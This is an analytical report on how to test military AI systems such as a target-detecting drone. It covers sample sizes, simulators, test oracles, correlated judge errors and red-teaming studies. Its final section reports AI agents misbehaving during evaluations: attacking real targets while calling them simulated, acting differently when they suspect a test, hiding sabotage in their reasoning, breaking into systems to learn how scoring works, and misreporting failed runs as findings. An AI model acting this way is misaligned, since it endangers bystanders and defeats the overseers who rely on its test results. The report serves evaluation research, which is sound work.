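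At four live flights a day, 299 flights take about 11 weeks and 2,995 take more than two years, by which time the contractor will probably have retrained the model. A hundred computers that each simulate a sortie in ten minutes can run 2,995 sorties in about five hours. Live flights alone are therefore rarely practical for a requirement of 99.9% or stricter, and hiring more testers would not help much.

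The formula depends on assumptions that are easy to violate. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains that the simple version assumes the same probability of failure on every run. The trials must also be random draws from the conditions in which troops will use the system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that a team's existing test cases often follow a different distribution. For example, 299 summer flights without a failure support a claim only about summer conditions.

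A team that expects some failures can estimate the failure rate with a margin of error. Under the approximation in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a team that expects a failure rate of 0.5% needs about 1,200 trials to get a margin of 0.4 percentage points, which would keep the whole interval below 1%.

Automated tools make independence the easiest premise to violate. Suppose a tool scores a model on 3,000 video frames, 100 from each of 30 flights. Frames from the same flight show the same tank in the same light, so the model tends to get them all right or all wrong. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per flight and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 3,000 frames provide about as much information as 59 independent trials. That is enough to show 95% reliability,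 but a team that treated every frame as an independent trial would think it had shown 99.9%.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Random trials mostly test common conditions, whereas combinatorial testing includes every small combination of conditions at least once. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid *t*-way combinations of values that appear in a set. For example, "snow and dusk" and "snow and long range" are both 2-way combinations.

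This takes surprisingly few tests, because each test contains many combinations. In an example from Rick Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, but 13 well-chosen tests include every combination of settings for any three switches. His larger example is a pizza order with ten choices and 184,320 possible results. For that order, 32 tests cover all the pairs, 570 cover all the four-way combinations and 8,330 cover all the six-way combinations.

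The case for testing combinations of no more than six factors is empirical. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures in its studies of software failures between 1999 and 2004, and that NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six. Several studies found that four-way to six-way coverage caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught. NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but warns that it isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

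Those studies mostly concern conventional software, in which a faulty combination usually fails whenever it occurs. A learned detector might instead find 19 out of 20 tanks in snow at dusk, so a single test of that combination would pass 95% of the time. Testers would have to repeat each combination to measure its failure rate, so the sample-size formula applies again. They must also divide continuous conditions such as range into bands, and a weakness could lie inside one band. NIST's own course slides on autonomy raise the question of whether the one-to-six-factor pattern holds for autonomous systems.

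Coverage is still useful for finding gaps. A program can list the combinations missing from a training set in seconds, and if the list includes tanks in snow at dusk, testers know to photograph them next. NIST and Virginia Tech are developing such methods for AI, and staff from the Pentagon test office attended the project's opening workshop, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2024).

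### Why more runs don't correct a biased simulator

A simulator lets a team run enough sorties, but the simulated drone may fail at a different rate from the real one. Suppose the drone fails on 5% of real sorties and 2% of simulated ones, perhaps because the simulated lens never gets dirty. After a million simulated runs, the 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.03 percentage points either side of 2%, but the estimate is still 3 points below the real failure rate.

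Root-mean-square error combines this bias with the error that comes from chance:

*RMSE = √(bias² + p(1 − p)/n)*

Here *p* is the failure rate in the tests and *n* is the number of trials. As simulated runs increase, the chance term approaches zero and the error approaches 3 percentage points. Live flights under representative conditions have no bias, so their error is √(0.05 × 0.95/*n*), which falls below 3 points at 53 flights. On this measure, 53 live flights are better than unlimited simulation. The estimate they give is still imprecise, since about one in 15 sets of 53 flights would contain no failures.

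Speed can also be misleading in the search for faults, because the type of test run can matter more than the number. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one for testing automated driving. The simple simulator ran the most tests but found the fewest failures in every configuration. The paper's own method, which chooses a simulator for each test, found 17% more failures on one driving system and 22% more on another than choosing at random.

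Using live flights to correct the simulator is a good way to address the bias problem. In one version, called prediction-powered inference, a team simulates thousands of sorties and flies a random sample of them for real under matching conditions. It then adds the average difference between the live and simulated results to the simulator's overall average. For example, if 200 paired sorties produce ten live failures and four simulated ones, the correction is 3 points, which raises a simulated failure rate of 2% to 5%.

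The corrected estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, but it saves more real flights when the simulator fails on the same sorties as the drone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of real trials falls by roughly the squared correlation between predictions and real outcomes, provided predictions are plentiful. A squared correlation of 0.5 halves the number, and 0.9 cuts it by up to 90%. The paper also shows that no other way of estimating an average can do better with the same predictions.

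Their formula for yes-or-no outcomes shows that simulation may save the drone team few live flights. If the drone fails on 5% of real sorties and 2% of simulated ones, and every simulated failure matches a real one, the squared correlation is 0.39. The team could then replace its 53 live flights with about 33 live flights and a large number of simulated ones. If only half the simulated failures match real ones, the squared correlation drops to 0.09 and the saving almost disappears. A simulator that misses most real failures can't save many flights, even if its overall success rate is close to the real one.

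Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the method on software that controls robot arms. They needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials to get similar bounds on performance, which is useful but well short of replacing live trials. In one case, the simulator was too far from reality to help.

Defence researchers have proposed a Bayesian version. *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* (Freeman, Wach et al., 2023) links results from a simulation, a cheap prototype and the fielded system through conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the real drone misses a target that the prototype detected. With good estimates of these probabilities, a team could do most of its testing on the simulation and prototype, but getting good estimates requires trials of the real system. The paper presents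 its framework as groundwork and demonstrates it on two small commercial drones.

A Bayesian team also has to choose how much weight to give the simulator. Suppose it treats simulation as worth 1,000 live trials with a 2% failure rate, then flies 100 live sorties and sees five failures. Its estimate barely changes, rising to 25 failures in 1,100 trials, or 2.3%. If it had treated simulation as worth 50 trials, the estimate would be 4%. An official who accredits a simulator makes a similar judgement, and running more simulations can't show how much weight the simulator deserves.

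Calibration is least available for the systems where testers most need it. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) observe in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They propose treating such systems like medical residents. Troops would first use the least risky function under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. This produces realistic data, but people must then judge the recorded decisions.

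### The oracle problem

A program can run a million sorties overnight, but it can't score them without a test oracle, a means of telling right actions from wrong ones. Software engineers call the difficulty of finding a reliable oracle the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles, and sorts them by what a tester would cite to defend a verdict. In its running example, a function that identifies leap years returns "false" for 1900, and a tester can defend that result by citing the calendar rule.

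Their seven sources of authority apply to the drone as follows.

| Source of the verdict | Example for the drone | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious malfunction | The flight software crashes | Any wrong answer that causes no crash |
| Written specification | The drone must stay inside a permitted area | Anything the specification leaves out |
| Separate implementation | Two programs compute the same target's coordinates | Mistakes common to both programs |
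| Previous version | The retrained model must find every tank the old one found | Faults the old version already had |
| Current program or its existing tests | A new test treats today's output as the expected output | Faults already in the program |
| A person's criteria | A pilot decides whether breaking off an approach was sensible | Whatever the pilot overlooks or misjudges |
| A language model's own knowledge | A model grades a report without a written standard | Errors in knowledge that nobody can inspect |

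Software can check a test result when someone can state the criterion precisely and the test records everything needed to apply it. This is easier in simulation, because the simulator records the exact position of each target, such as a tank, and software can score every detection without a human label. Software can check altitude limits, forbidden areas, response times and collisions in the same way.

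Testers can sometimes check a system without knowing the right answer by comparing its outputs for related inputs, a method called metamorphic testing. If software mirrors an image from left to right, a tank detector should find the same tanks in mirrored positions. When it doesn't, at least one answer is wrong. But if the detector misses the same tank in both images, the answers agree and the detector passes the check. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recommends metamorphic testing for systems built on language models, where there are rarely enough human labels for all the tests.

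Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 561,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, all now several generations old. In one test, GPT-4 changed its answer to a logic question when they paraphrased the input. The tests flagged a fault 18% of the time on average, and caught some failures that testing against labels had missed. But when the researchers checked 937 flags by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from the relations used in the tests, for example because rewriting a sentence can change its meaning.

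AI-written tests can hide faults. A language model that reads a faulty program may assume that what the program does is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the resulting test passes on the faulty code, so a team that judges tests by whether they pass will favour tests that accept the fault. Suppose a programming error makes the drone report its position 50 metres too far north. An AI-written test that expects the 50-metre error will pass until an engineer fixes the program, and will then fail on the correct position. A model that worked from the written requirement would avoid this, but just over half the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed use no specification.

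Some decisions have no agreed answer for a test to check against. If a drone turns away from a tank it has found, it may have recognised a decoy or lost the target. Porter and colleagues call for ways to tell "brilliance from blunders", which becomes harder as systems begin to choose actions that their testers would not have chosen. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes life-and-death medical triage scenarios in which there is often no right answer, and labels each option by the attitude it reflects, such as a high or low aversion to risk. A program can then check whether a model chooses as a risk-averse medic would, but commanders still have to decide how risk-averse they want it to be.

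That last example suggests that automation can partly get round the oracle problem, because an expert need not judge every run. Once the Army has decided what the drone should do when a bus enters its view, software can apply the rule to a million sorties at almost no cost. The need for experts then depends much more on the number of new kinds of situation than on the number of runs. AI agents, which choose their own steps and tools, meet new situations more often, so experts have more to decide.

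A language-model judge can grade cases that no simple rule covers, but testers have to check the judge first. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) consider such judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. One precaution is to use several judges and trust them when they agree.

### Shared blind spots

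How much agreement between judges is worth depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

*p² + ρp(1 − p)*

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The second checker still catches 45% of the faults the first one missed, but a team that assumed independence would expect only 1% of faults to get past both, less than a fifth of the actual rate.

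Correlations of this size occur among AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared language models' judgments of which of two chatbot answers was better with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the usual statistical measure, the three provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent judges with 92% accuracy would have reached about 98%. On a different set of answers about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the judges' average of 71%.

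Using judges from different companies may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier models from one company and those from several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable. If this trend continues, judges will make fewer mistakes as they improve but will be less likely to catch one another's.

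Part of the measured correlation may come from wrong labels. When the label is wrong and every judge is right, the researchers record a shared error. This matters most for accurate judges, which have few other errors. If 3% of labels were wrong and three judges were otherwise independent, each with a measured accuracy of 92%, their errors would appear to correlate at about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of labels hardly affected their result, but they used five small models, each prompted in two ways, and these made many more mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge shared errors, and it also lists disagreement among the human raters as a possible cause. The figure of 0.56 could therefore be too high, though wrong labels probably don't explain all of it.

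Human experts have the same problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each separately write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every programmer and agent had to interpret.

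These are errors in writing programs, but the same reasoning applies to people who judge tests. Two testers who took the same course and spent their careers on desert ranges may both overlook winter camouflage. A commander would learn little more from their agreement than from one tester's opinion.

Imperfect redundancy can still be valuable. Ron and colleagues found that letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they had twelve models solve 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

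A team should therefore choose a second checker for its different mistakes as well as its accuracy. Suppose an AI judge misses 10% of faults and an expert misses 15%, but the correlation between their errors is only 0.1. Together they miss 2.6%, less than half the 5.5% that two similar AI judges would miss. Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect when they combined frontier models with much weaker ones, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier models. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the independent information and made the majority vote slightly more accurate, though on one of the two datasets GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better on their own. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. For a weapon, an expert would have to prepare that set.

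### The work that automation creates

Suppose a tool runs a million simulated sorties and flags 1% of them, or 10,000, for a person to examine. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 833 hours, or nearly 21 weeks for one full-time analyst. If 60% of the flags are real faults, as in the sample that Cho and colleagues examined, the analyst spends about 333 of those hours on false alarms. A failure that involves the camera, the flight software and the radio link would probably take longer than five minutes to review.

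Grouping similar flags can greatly reduce this work. If the 10,000 flags fall into 50 groups and the analyst examines ten from each, the work takes about 42 hours. The experiments with AI-written programs give some reason to expect such groups, since Ron and colleagues traced most failures to a few recurring bugs. But software usually groups failures by how they look, and Nogueira and colleagues found that failures with different patterns often had the same cause, so an analyst may investigate one bug several times. Grouping failures that have different causes is more dangerous, because the analyst may miss a bug entirely. If a group of 200 missed tanks contains one with a different cause, an analyst who examines ten at random has a 5% chance of seeing it.

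An analyst also needs to check a sample of the 990,000 sorties that passed, because the tool may have missed some failures. By the same sample-size formula, the analyst would have to examine 2,995 of these verdicts and find no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong. At five minutes each, this takes about 250 hours. The sample size is the same whether the tool ran a million sorties or a billion, so the review time per sortie falls as test runs get larger. The analyst has to repeat at least some of this work when engineers change the tool or the kind of mission.

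A team could give the review to a language model and have people examine only the cases it finds doubtful. This would save a lot of time if the model's errors differed from those of the original checker. If both models miss the same kinds of fault, the language model won't flag those faults as doubtful, and people won't examine them.

### Limits that human testers share

Showing 99% reliability takes 299 failure-free tests, whether they are live flights or computer runs, and live flights take far longer. An expert may have good reasons to trust a drone after 20 flights, such as knowledge of its design or of similar aircraft. Those reasons are additional evidence that a statistician could include in a Bayesian estimate and another expert could dispute.

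Live trials can be biased too. Safety rules may forbid jamming near a town, and soldiers who play the enemy know that a drone is coming. Suppose the drone fails on 3% of range flights but would fail on 5% of combat sorties. After about 73 flights, the error from chance is smaller than this 2-point bias, and further flights mainly refine the estimate of how the drone performs on the range. Testers usually can't measure this bias before a war, but they can make the trials more realistic.

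The oracle problem also applies to people. An expert can judge a difficult case, but *From Untestable to Testable* notes that human labellers may not agree on what a correct answer looks like. Two pilots might disagree about whether the drone should have turned away from the tank. They can at least explain and debate their reasons, and the disagreement may reveal that the requirement was unclear.

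Automated testing creates most of the work of reviewing failures. A live trial of 53 flights with a 5% failure rate produces about three failures, and the crew may have seen all of them. People at a live trial can also notice problems that nobody wrote a check for. If a drone finds every tank but its engine noise gives away the platoon's position, an automated test that scores only detections will record a perfect result, but soldiers on the ground will probably report the noise.

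## Experiments comparing automated tools with human testers

A fair comparison of an automated tool with a team of human testers would give both the same system and the same budget. The organisers would plant faults in the system beforehand so that they could count how many each missed. No such experiment on a military AI system seems to be public, and the nearest studies are civilian. In one, people tried to defeat chatbots on a practice site, some by hand and some with programs. In others, software searched open-source code for security flaws, or language models graded work that people had also graded.

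These results apply fairly well to a language model that writes up the armoured-vehicle drone's detections, less well to the drone's vision model, and hardly at all to a tired platoon's use of the drone in the rain.

### Finding failures

The largest direct comparison concerns language models. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to defeat 30 AI systems on Crucible, an open practice site. The attacker usually had to extract information that the system was supposed to protect, and the site recorded whether each attempt worked. People could type into a chat window or write a program that sent messages for them. Those who used a program against a system defeated it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

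A person chose the approach and wrote the code for each of those programs, so the comparison is between people with tools and people without them. It supports giving testers software, but it can't show what would happen if software replaced them.

Even the 22-point gap is hard to interpret, because people chose their own method. Someone who writes a program to solve a puzzle probably has more skill and patience than someone who types three messages and gives up. The researchers also initially labelled any session of ten or fewer messages as manual, so people who left early lowered the manual success rate. A program that won within ten messages would also have counted as manual, which would have raised that rate. Two language models did some of the later sorting, and their results differed considerably. Claude 3.7 identified 580 sessions as automated, while GPT-4o identified 881.

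People who combined programs with manual work succeeded 63.1% of the time, while those who relied on programs alone succeeded 76.9% of the time. People probably mixed methods on challenges where their first approach had already failed, so these figures are not good evidence that manual work made the programs less effective.

Comparing the two methods on the same challenge controls for difficulty. In the figures Mulla and colleagues give for each challenge, automation did better on 25 of the 30 and worse on five. The pattern is consistent, but some of the groups are tiny. On a challenge called Turtle, the success rate was 75% with automation and 8% by hand, but the 75% appears to represent three people out of four. On Brig1, the hardest challenge, the rates were 6% with automation and 4% by hand.

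Automated attackers also made far more attempts. The paper reports averages of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. These are probably averages per person per challenge, since they match the total number of attempts only on that reading. If so, automated attackers made about 680 attempts per solved challenge, and manual attackers made about 17. Part of the difference comes from people writing programs for the harder challenges, and one person made 37,698 attempts.

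Making 680 attempts on a chatbot takes few resources. The same is true of a simulated drone, though the results are useful only if the simulator is accurate enough that the real drone would fail in the same ways. On a test range, each attempt requires a real flight, so a method that needs hundreds of attempts is impractical however often it eventually succeeds. The ability to guess where a system will fail is therefore much more valuable on a test range.

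The paper's speed figures are less helpful. Its summary reports that successful manual attackers were 5.2 times faster than those who used automation, but the median times of 1.5 minutes for manual attacks and 11.6 for automated ones imply nearly eight times. Neither figure is a fair comparison, because few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve by hand in two minutes.

The Crucible data also provide a rough human error rate. At least seven people solved each challenge, so every system had a weakness to find, but people working by hand missed it 52.4% of the time. Many were casual visitors, so a professional red team would presumably do better.

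A large group of testers can find a weakness that most of its members miss. Only 14 of the 311 people who attempted Brig1 succeeded (4.5%). If each tester had that chance of success and worked independently, a team would need about 65 testers for a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. Few test organisations could spare 65 people to look for one weakness. Automation is an obvious alternative, but it hardly helped on Brig1.

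An automated tool can also produce many successful attacks that differ little from one another. According to *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a language model trained to attack another by being rewarded for success tends to repeat a few patterns that work, a problem researchers call mode collapse. A fair comparison would therefore count separate weaknesses instead of successful attacks.

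From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that could find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, seven of these systems ran for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest.

The organisers had planted flaws in the software, so they could measure what the systems missed. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reported 70 known flaws, of which the systems together found 54 (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). DARPA later published higher figures of 86% and 68%, probably because the organisers had cut the total to 63 flaws, which would give those percentages for the same 54 and 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the flaws and repaired 25%.

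The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. When DARPA announced the results, the systems had produced repairs for 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Repairs took 45 minutes on average. Computing and language-model fees for the final came to about $359,000, or roughly $152 per successful task, excluding the pay of the engineers who built the systems.

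These results are strong evidence that software can do a complete testing task alone, from search to repair. They don't show that it does so better than people, because no human team searched the same programs. The task also suits automation unusually well. An input that makes a program misbehave is often enough to prove a security flaw, and anyone can rerun it to check. There is no equivalent way to prove that a drone's questionable route was a mistake. The percentages are for all seven systems combined, so a buyer of one system should expect lower ones. They also cover only the kinds of flaw that people thought to plant in the programs.

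The Pentagon could copy the design by having engineers build faults into a version of the drone, such as a detector that fails on vehicles under trees or a flight program that mishandles a lost radio link, and then giving that version to an automated tool and to a test team. If the tool found 77% of the faults and the team found 60%, each would have to search for about 113 faults to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Giving both the same faults would reduce that number somewhat. Experts would still have to invent dozens of realistic faults, and a different group of experts would have to do the testing.

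In a public Pentagon exercise in autumn 2024, more than 200 participants, including clinicians and health care analysts, tested three popular language models for two uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports over 800 findings of potential biases and vulnerabilities. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, conducted the exercise, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025).

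The total works out to about four findings per participant, but it does not show how many of them were distinct, serious or even real faults. It also does not show how many an automated red team would have found, since the published accounts describe no automated team working on the same models. The exercise does illustrate the kind of knowledge that such testing needs. A summary that leaves out a patient's drug allergy may read as smoothly as one that includes it, and a clinician is much more likely to notice the omission.

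Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, reported that the Pentagon would turn the clinicians' work into repeatable datasets for evaluating later models. Software could then rerun their cases on every new chatbot at little cost. This is probably the most efficient combination of people and tools in any of these studies. But the cases come from what 200 people noticed about three models in 2024, and a newer model may make mistakes that none of those three made, so clinicians would have to add cases from time to time.

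### Judging results

Researchers have measured more directly how well language models judge work, because a person and a model can easily grade the same item. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, did this with the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. Because human evaluation is expensive, the Center built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and makes the same decision. The Center set the judge's pass mark so that it accepted about the same share of four earlier models' work as the human evaluators had, which was 3.3%.

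The judge then graded two newer models and accepted far too many of their projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that people accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the judge accepted 17.9%. For Claude Opus 4.8, people accepted 8.33% and the judge accepted 18.8%. People therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, and more if the judge rejected any that people accepted.

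A simple agreement score could have hidden this. The judge may have agreed with people on as many as 88% of GPT-5.5's projects, because both rejected most of them. When nearly all the work is bad, a judge can agree with experts most of the time and still be wrong about most of what it passes. Similarly, a judge that looks for rare failures among thousands of good results could agree with experts most of the time even if most of the failures it flags are false alarms.

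The automated judge matched people on the models that the Center used to calibrate it, but not on the next ones. The success rate roughly doubled from the earlier models to GPT-5.5 when people judged the results, but rose more than fivefold when the automated judge did. A military test team could make the same mistake if it checks its automated judge once and then uses it on every retrained version of a drone's reporting software. The team could then credit a new version with an improvement that it mostly lacks.

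According to the Center, this is because judging the work requires the skills needed to do it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom. It supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge could discover this only by opening the file in design software and inspecting the shape. Similarly, a language model that grades the drone's written reports can't tell whether they are true unless it can also examine the video well.

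The judge was much better at ranking models than at scoring them. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, though with only a handful of models. Developers could use a judge like this every night to find out which of two versions is better. Operational testers have to decide whether a system is good enough for combat, which depends on the scores themselves, and the judge's scores were wrong by a factor of two or three.

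The judge might still save human testers some work, because they could check only the 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects that it passed. This is safe only if the judge rarely rejects good work. Testers can't tell from the acceptance rates alone how often that happens, so they would also need to check a sample of the rejections.

Experts also disagree with one another, so no judge can agree with all of them. For GDPval (2025), OpenAI asked professionals to compare AI and human work from their own occupations. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time, while the automated grader agreed with experts about 66% of the time. The Center for AI Safety cites this five-point gap, along with OpenAI's warning that its grader is "not a full substitute for industry expert graders".

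On this evidence, a language model can agree with experts almost as often as they agree with each other. But experts' errors may go in different directions, so averaging several opinions can correct some of them. The Remote Labor Index judge mostly erred by accepting bad work, and, as with a biased simulator, collecting more of its verdicts would not have corrected the bias. A team considering an automated judge should check which kind of mistake it tends to make, as well as how many it makes.

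None of these studies measured how often experienced weapons testers miss faults or contradict each other. This is a serious gap because supporters of human testing rely on a standard for which there are no published measurements. The Army could get a first estimate cheaply by having two teams independently score the same recorded drone flights.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on work close to a test analyst's. It gave them tasks from its own staff's work, including planning research, coding and analysing data, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. By Epoch's standards, a person who submitted such work would have to revise it or start again.

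One of the errors is relevant to weapons testing. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A drone tester would make the same mistake by cutting off the video of some flights and reporting that the drone had missed its targets. When people explain failures, one of their main tasks is to separate faults in the test from faults in the system. The ArduPilot study found this difficult even with conventional software.

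Epoch now partly automates the making of basic charts in its daily work. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the evaluation. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that called for judgement. A Pentagon analyst could probably have a model make the charts in a test report now, but would still have to check what the charts were supposed to show.

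Newer models still fall short of human workers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six recent models met Epoch's employee standard, although Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If a test office used the same model to draft and check an evaluation, the model might therefore favor its own draft. A person could check it instead, or at least a different model, though models from different companies share many errors.

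Separate AI critics can be useful even when their final verdicts shouldn't be trusted. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that having an independent agent criticise each draft improved the results. Researchers from Princeton and elsewhere found both value and limits in such criticism when they had AI agents try to answer the main questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget and the option of having AI tools review its drafts. The papers' original authors graded the final versions.

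Both authors rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported that the AI reviews had already raised many of the same problems. The reviews were less accurate about how much the problems mattered. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reported that, on one paper, the agent's own reviews mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats to their existing findings. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool and cited it in their final reports.

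Two papers are a very small sample. The experts also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the same pattern could plausibly occur in military testing, where an AI reviewer might list the drone's missed tanks, late reports and confusing screen markers quite thoroughly but rate them all as minor. The agents' preference for the most lenient reviewer is also a reason not to let whoever built the system choose the judge, as American law tries to ensure with contractors and evaluation criteria.

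### Models that react to being tested

All these comparisons assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. A vehicle detector cannot recognise a test, although its test images may be unrepresentative. Language models and the agents built on them can sometimes recognise a test, and may then act differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated an accident in its own testing. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise and described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They took the model's record of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the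 target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the target.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm.

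This matters when choosing which tests to automate. Questions are the easiest test for an evaluation harness to run, but a harness that only asked questions would have given Mythos 5 a good mark. The researchers found the fault only by letting the model act over many steps. Automated tools did much of this work, including simulating the results of the model's actions and classifying its behaviour. People designed the added information and listed 15 arguments that the models used to dismiss a target as simulated, all of which the researchers considered clearly invalid.

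Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in these tests, but an automated score alone would not have shown whether this was because the model was safe or because it suspected a test. After examining its reasoning by hand, Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that part of the improvement over earlier models might be because it more often noticed that it could be in a safety test. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

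Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because some models also say this in real use. Good behaviour should count for less when the model suspects a test. For a test team, a failure is therefore usually worth reporting as it stands, while a pass needs further checking.

More realistic tests help up to a point. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulation of a coding assistant at work inside an AI company. Three Claude models could not reliably tell real work from the same tasks rerun in the simulation. When prompted, however, they could distinguish ordinary work from tests of whether they would misbehave, apparently because of the tasks themselves. Military testers would face the same difficulty with a command assistant. They can copy the screens and message formats of a real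 headquarters, but a message that tempts the assistant to exceed its orders may look unusual in any setting.

Testers also need to see a model's reasoning, not just its answers. In another set of tests, UK AISI looked at cases in which a model was continuing an act of sabotage it had already reasoned about. An early version of Mythos presented its work as harmless while reasoning otherwise in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A judge that read only the finished work could easily have missed this discrepancy. AISI's researchers could see the models' full reasoning in the Mythos 5 investigation. A Pentagon contract would have to secure the same access from the model's supplier.

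Some agents have targeted the scoring system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. If an agent learns this, its score no longer shows how well it can do the task. A test team therefore has to prevent the agent from accessing the scoring code, and have someone try to access it before the test begins.

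UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An agent on a computer needs strict limits on its network access. If the agent is flying a drone over a range, the test also needs a safety officer who can bring the drone down.

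## Evidence from military trials and simulations

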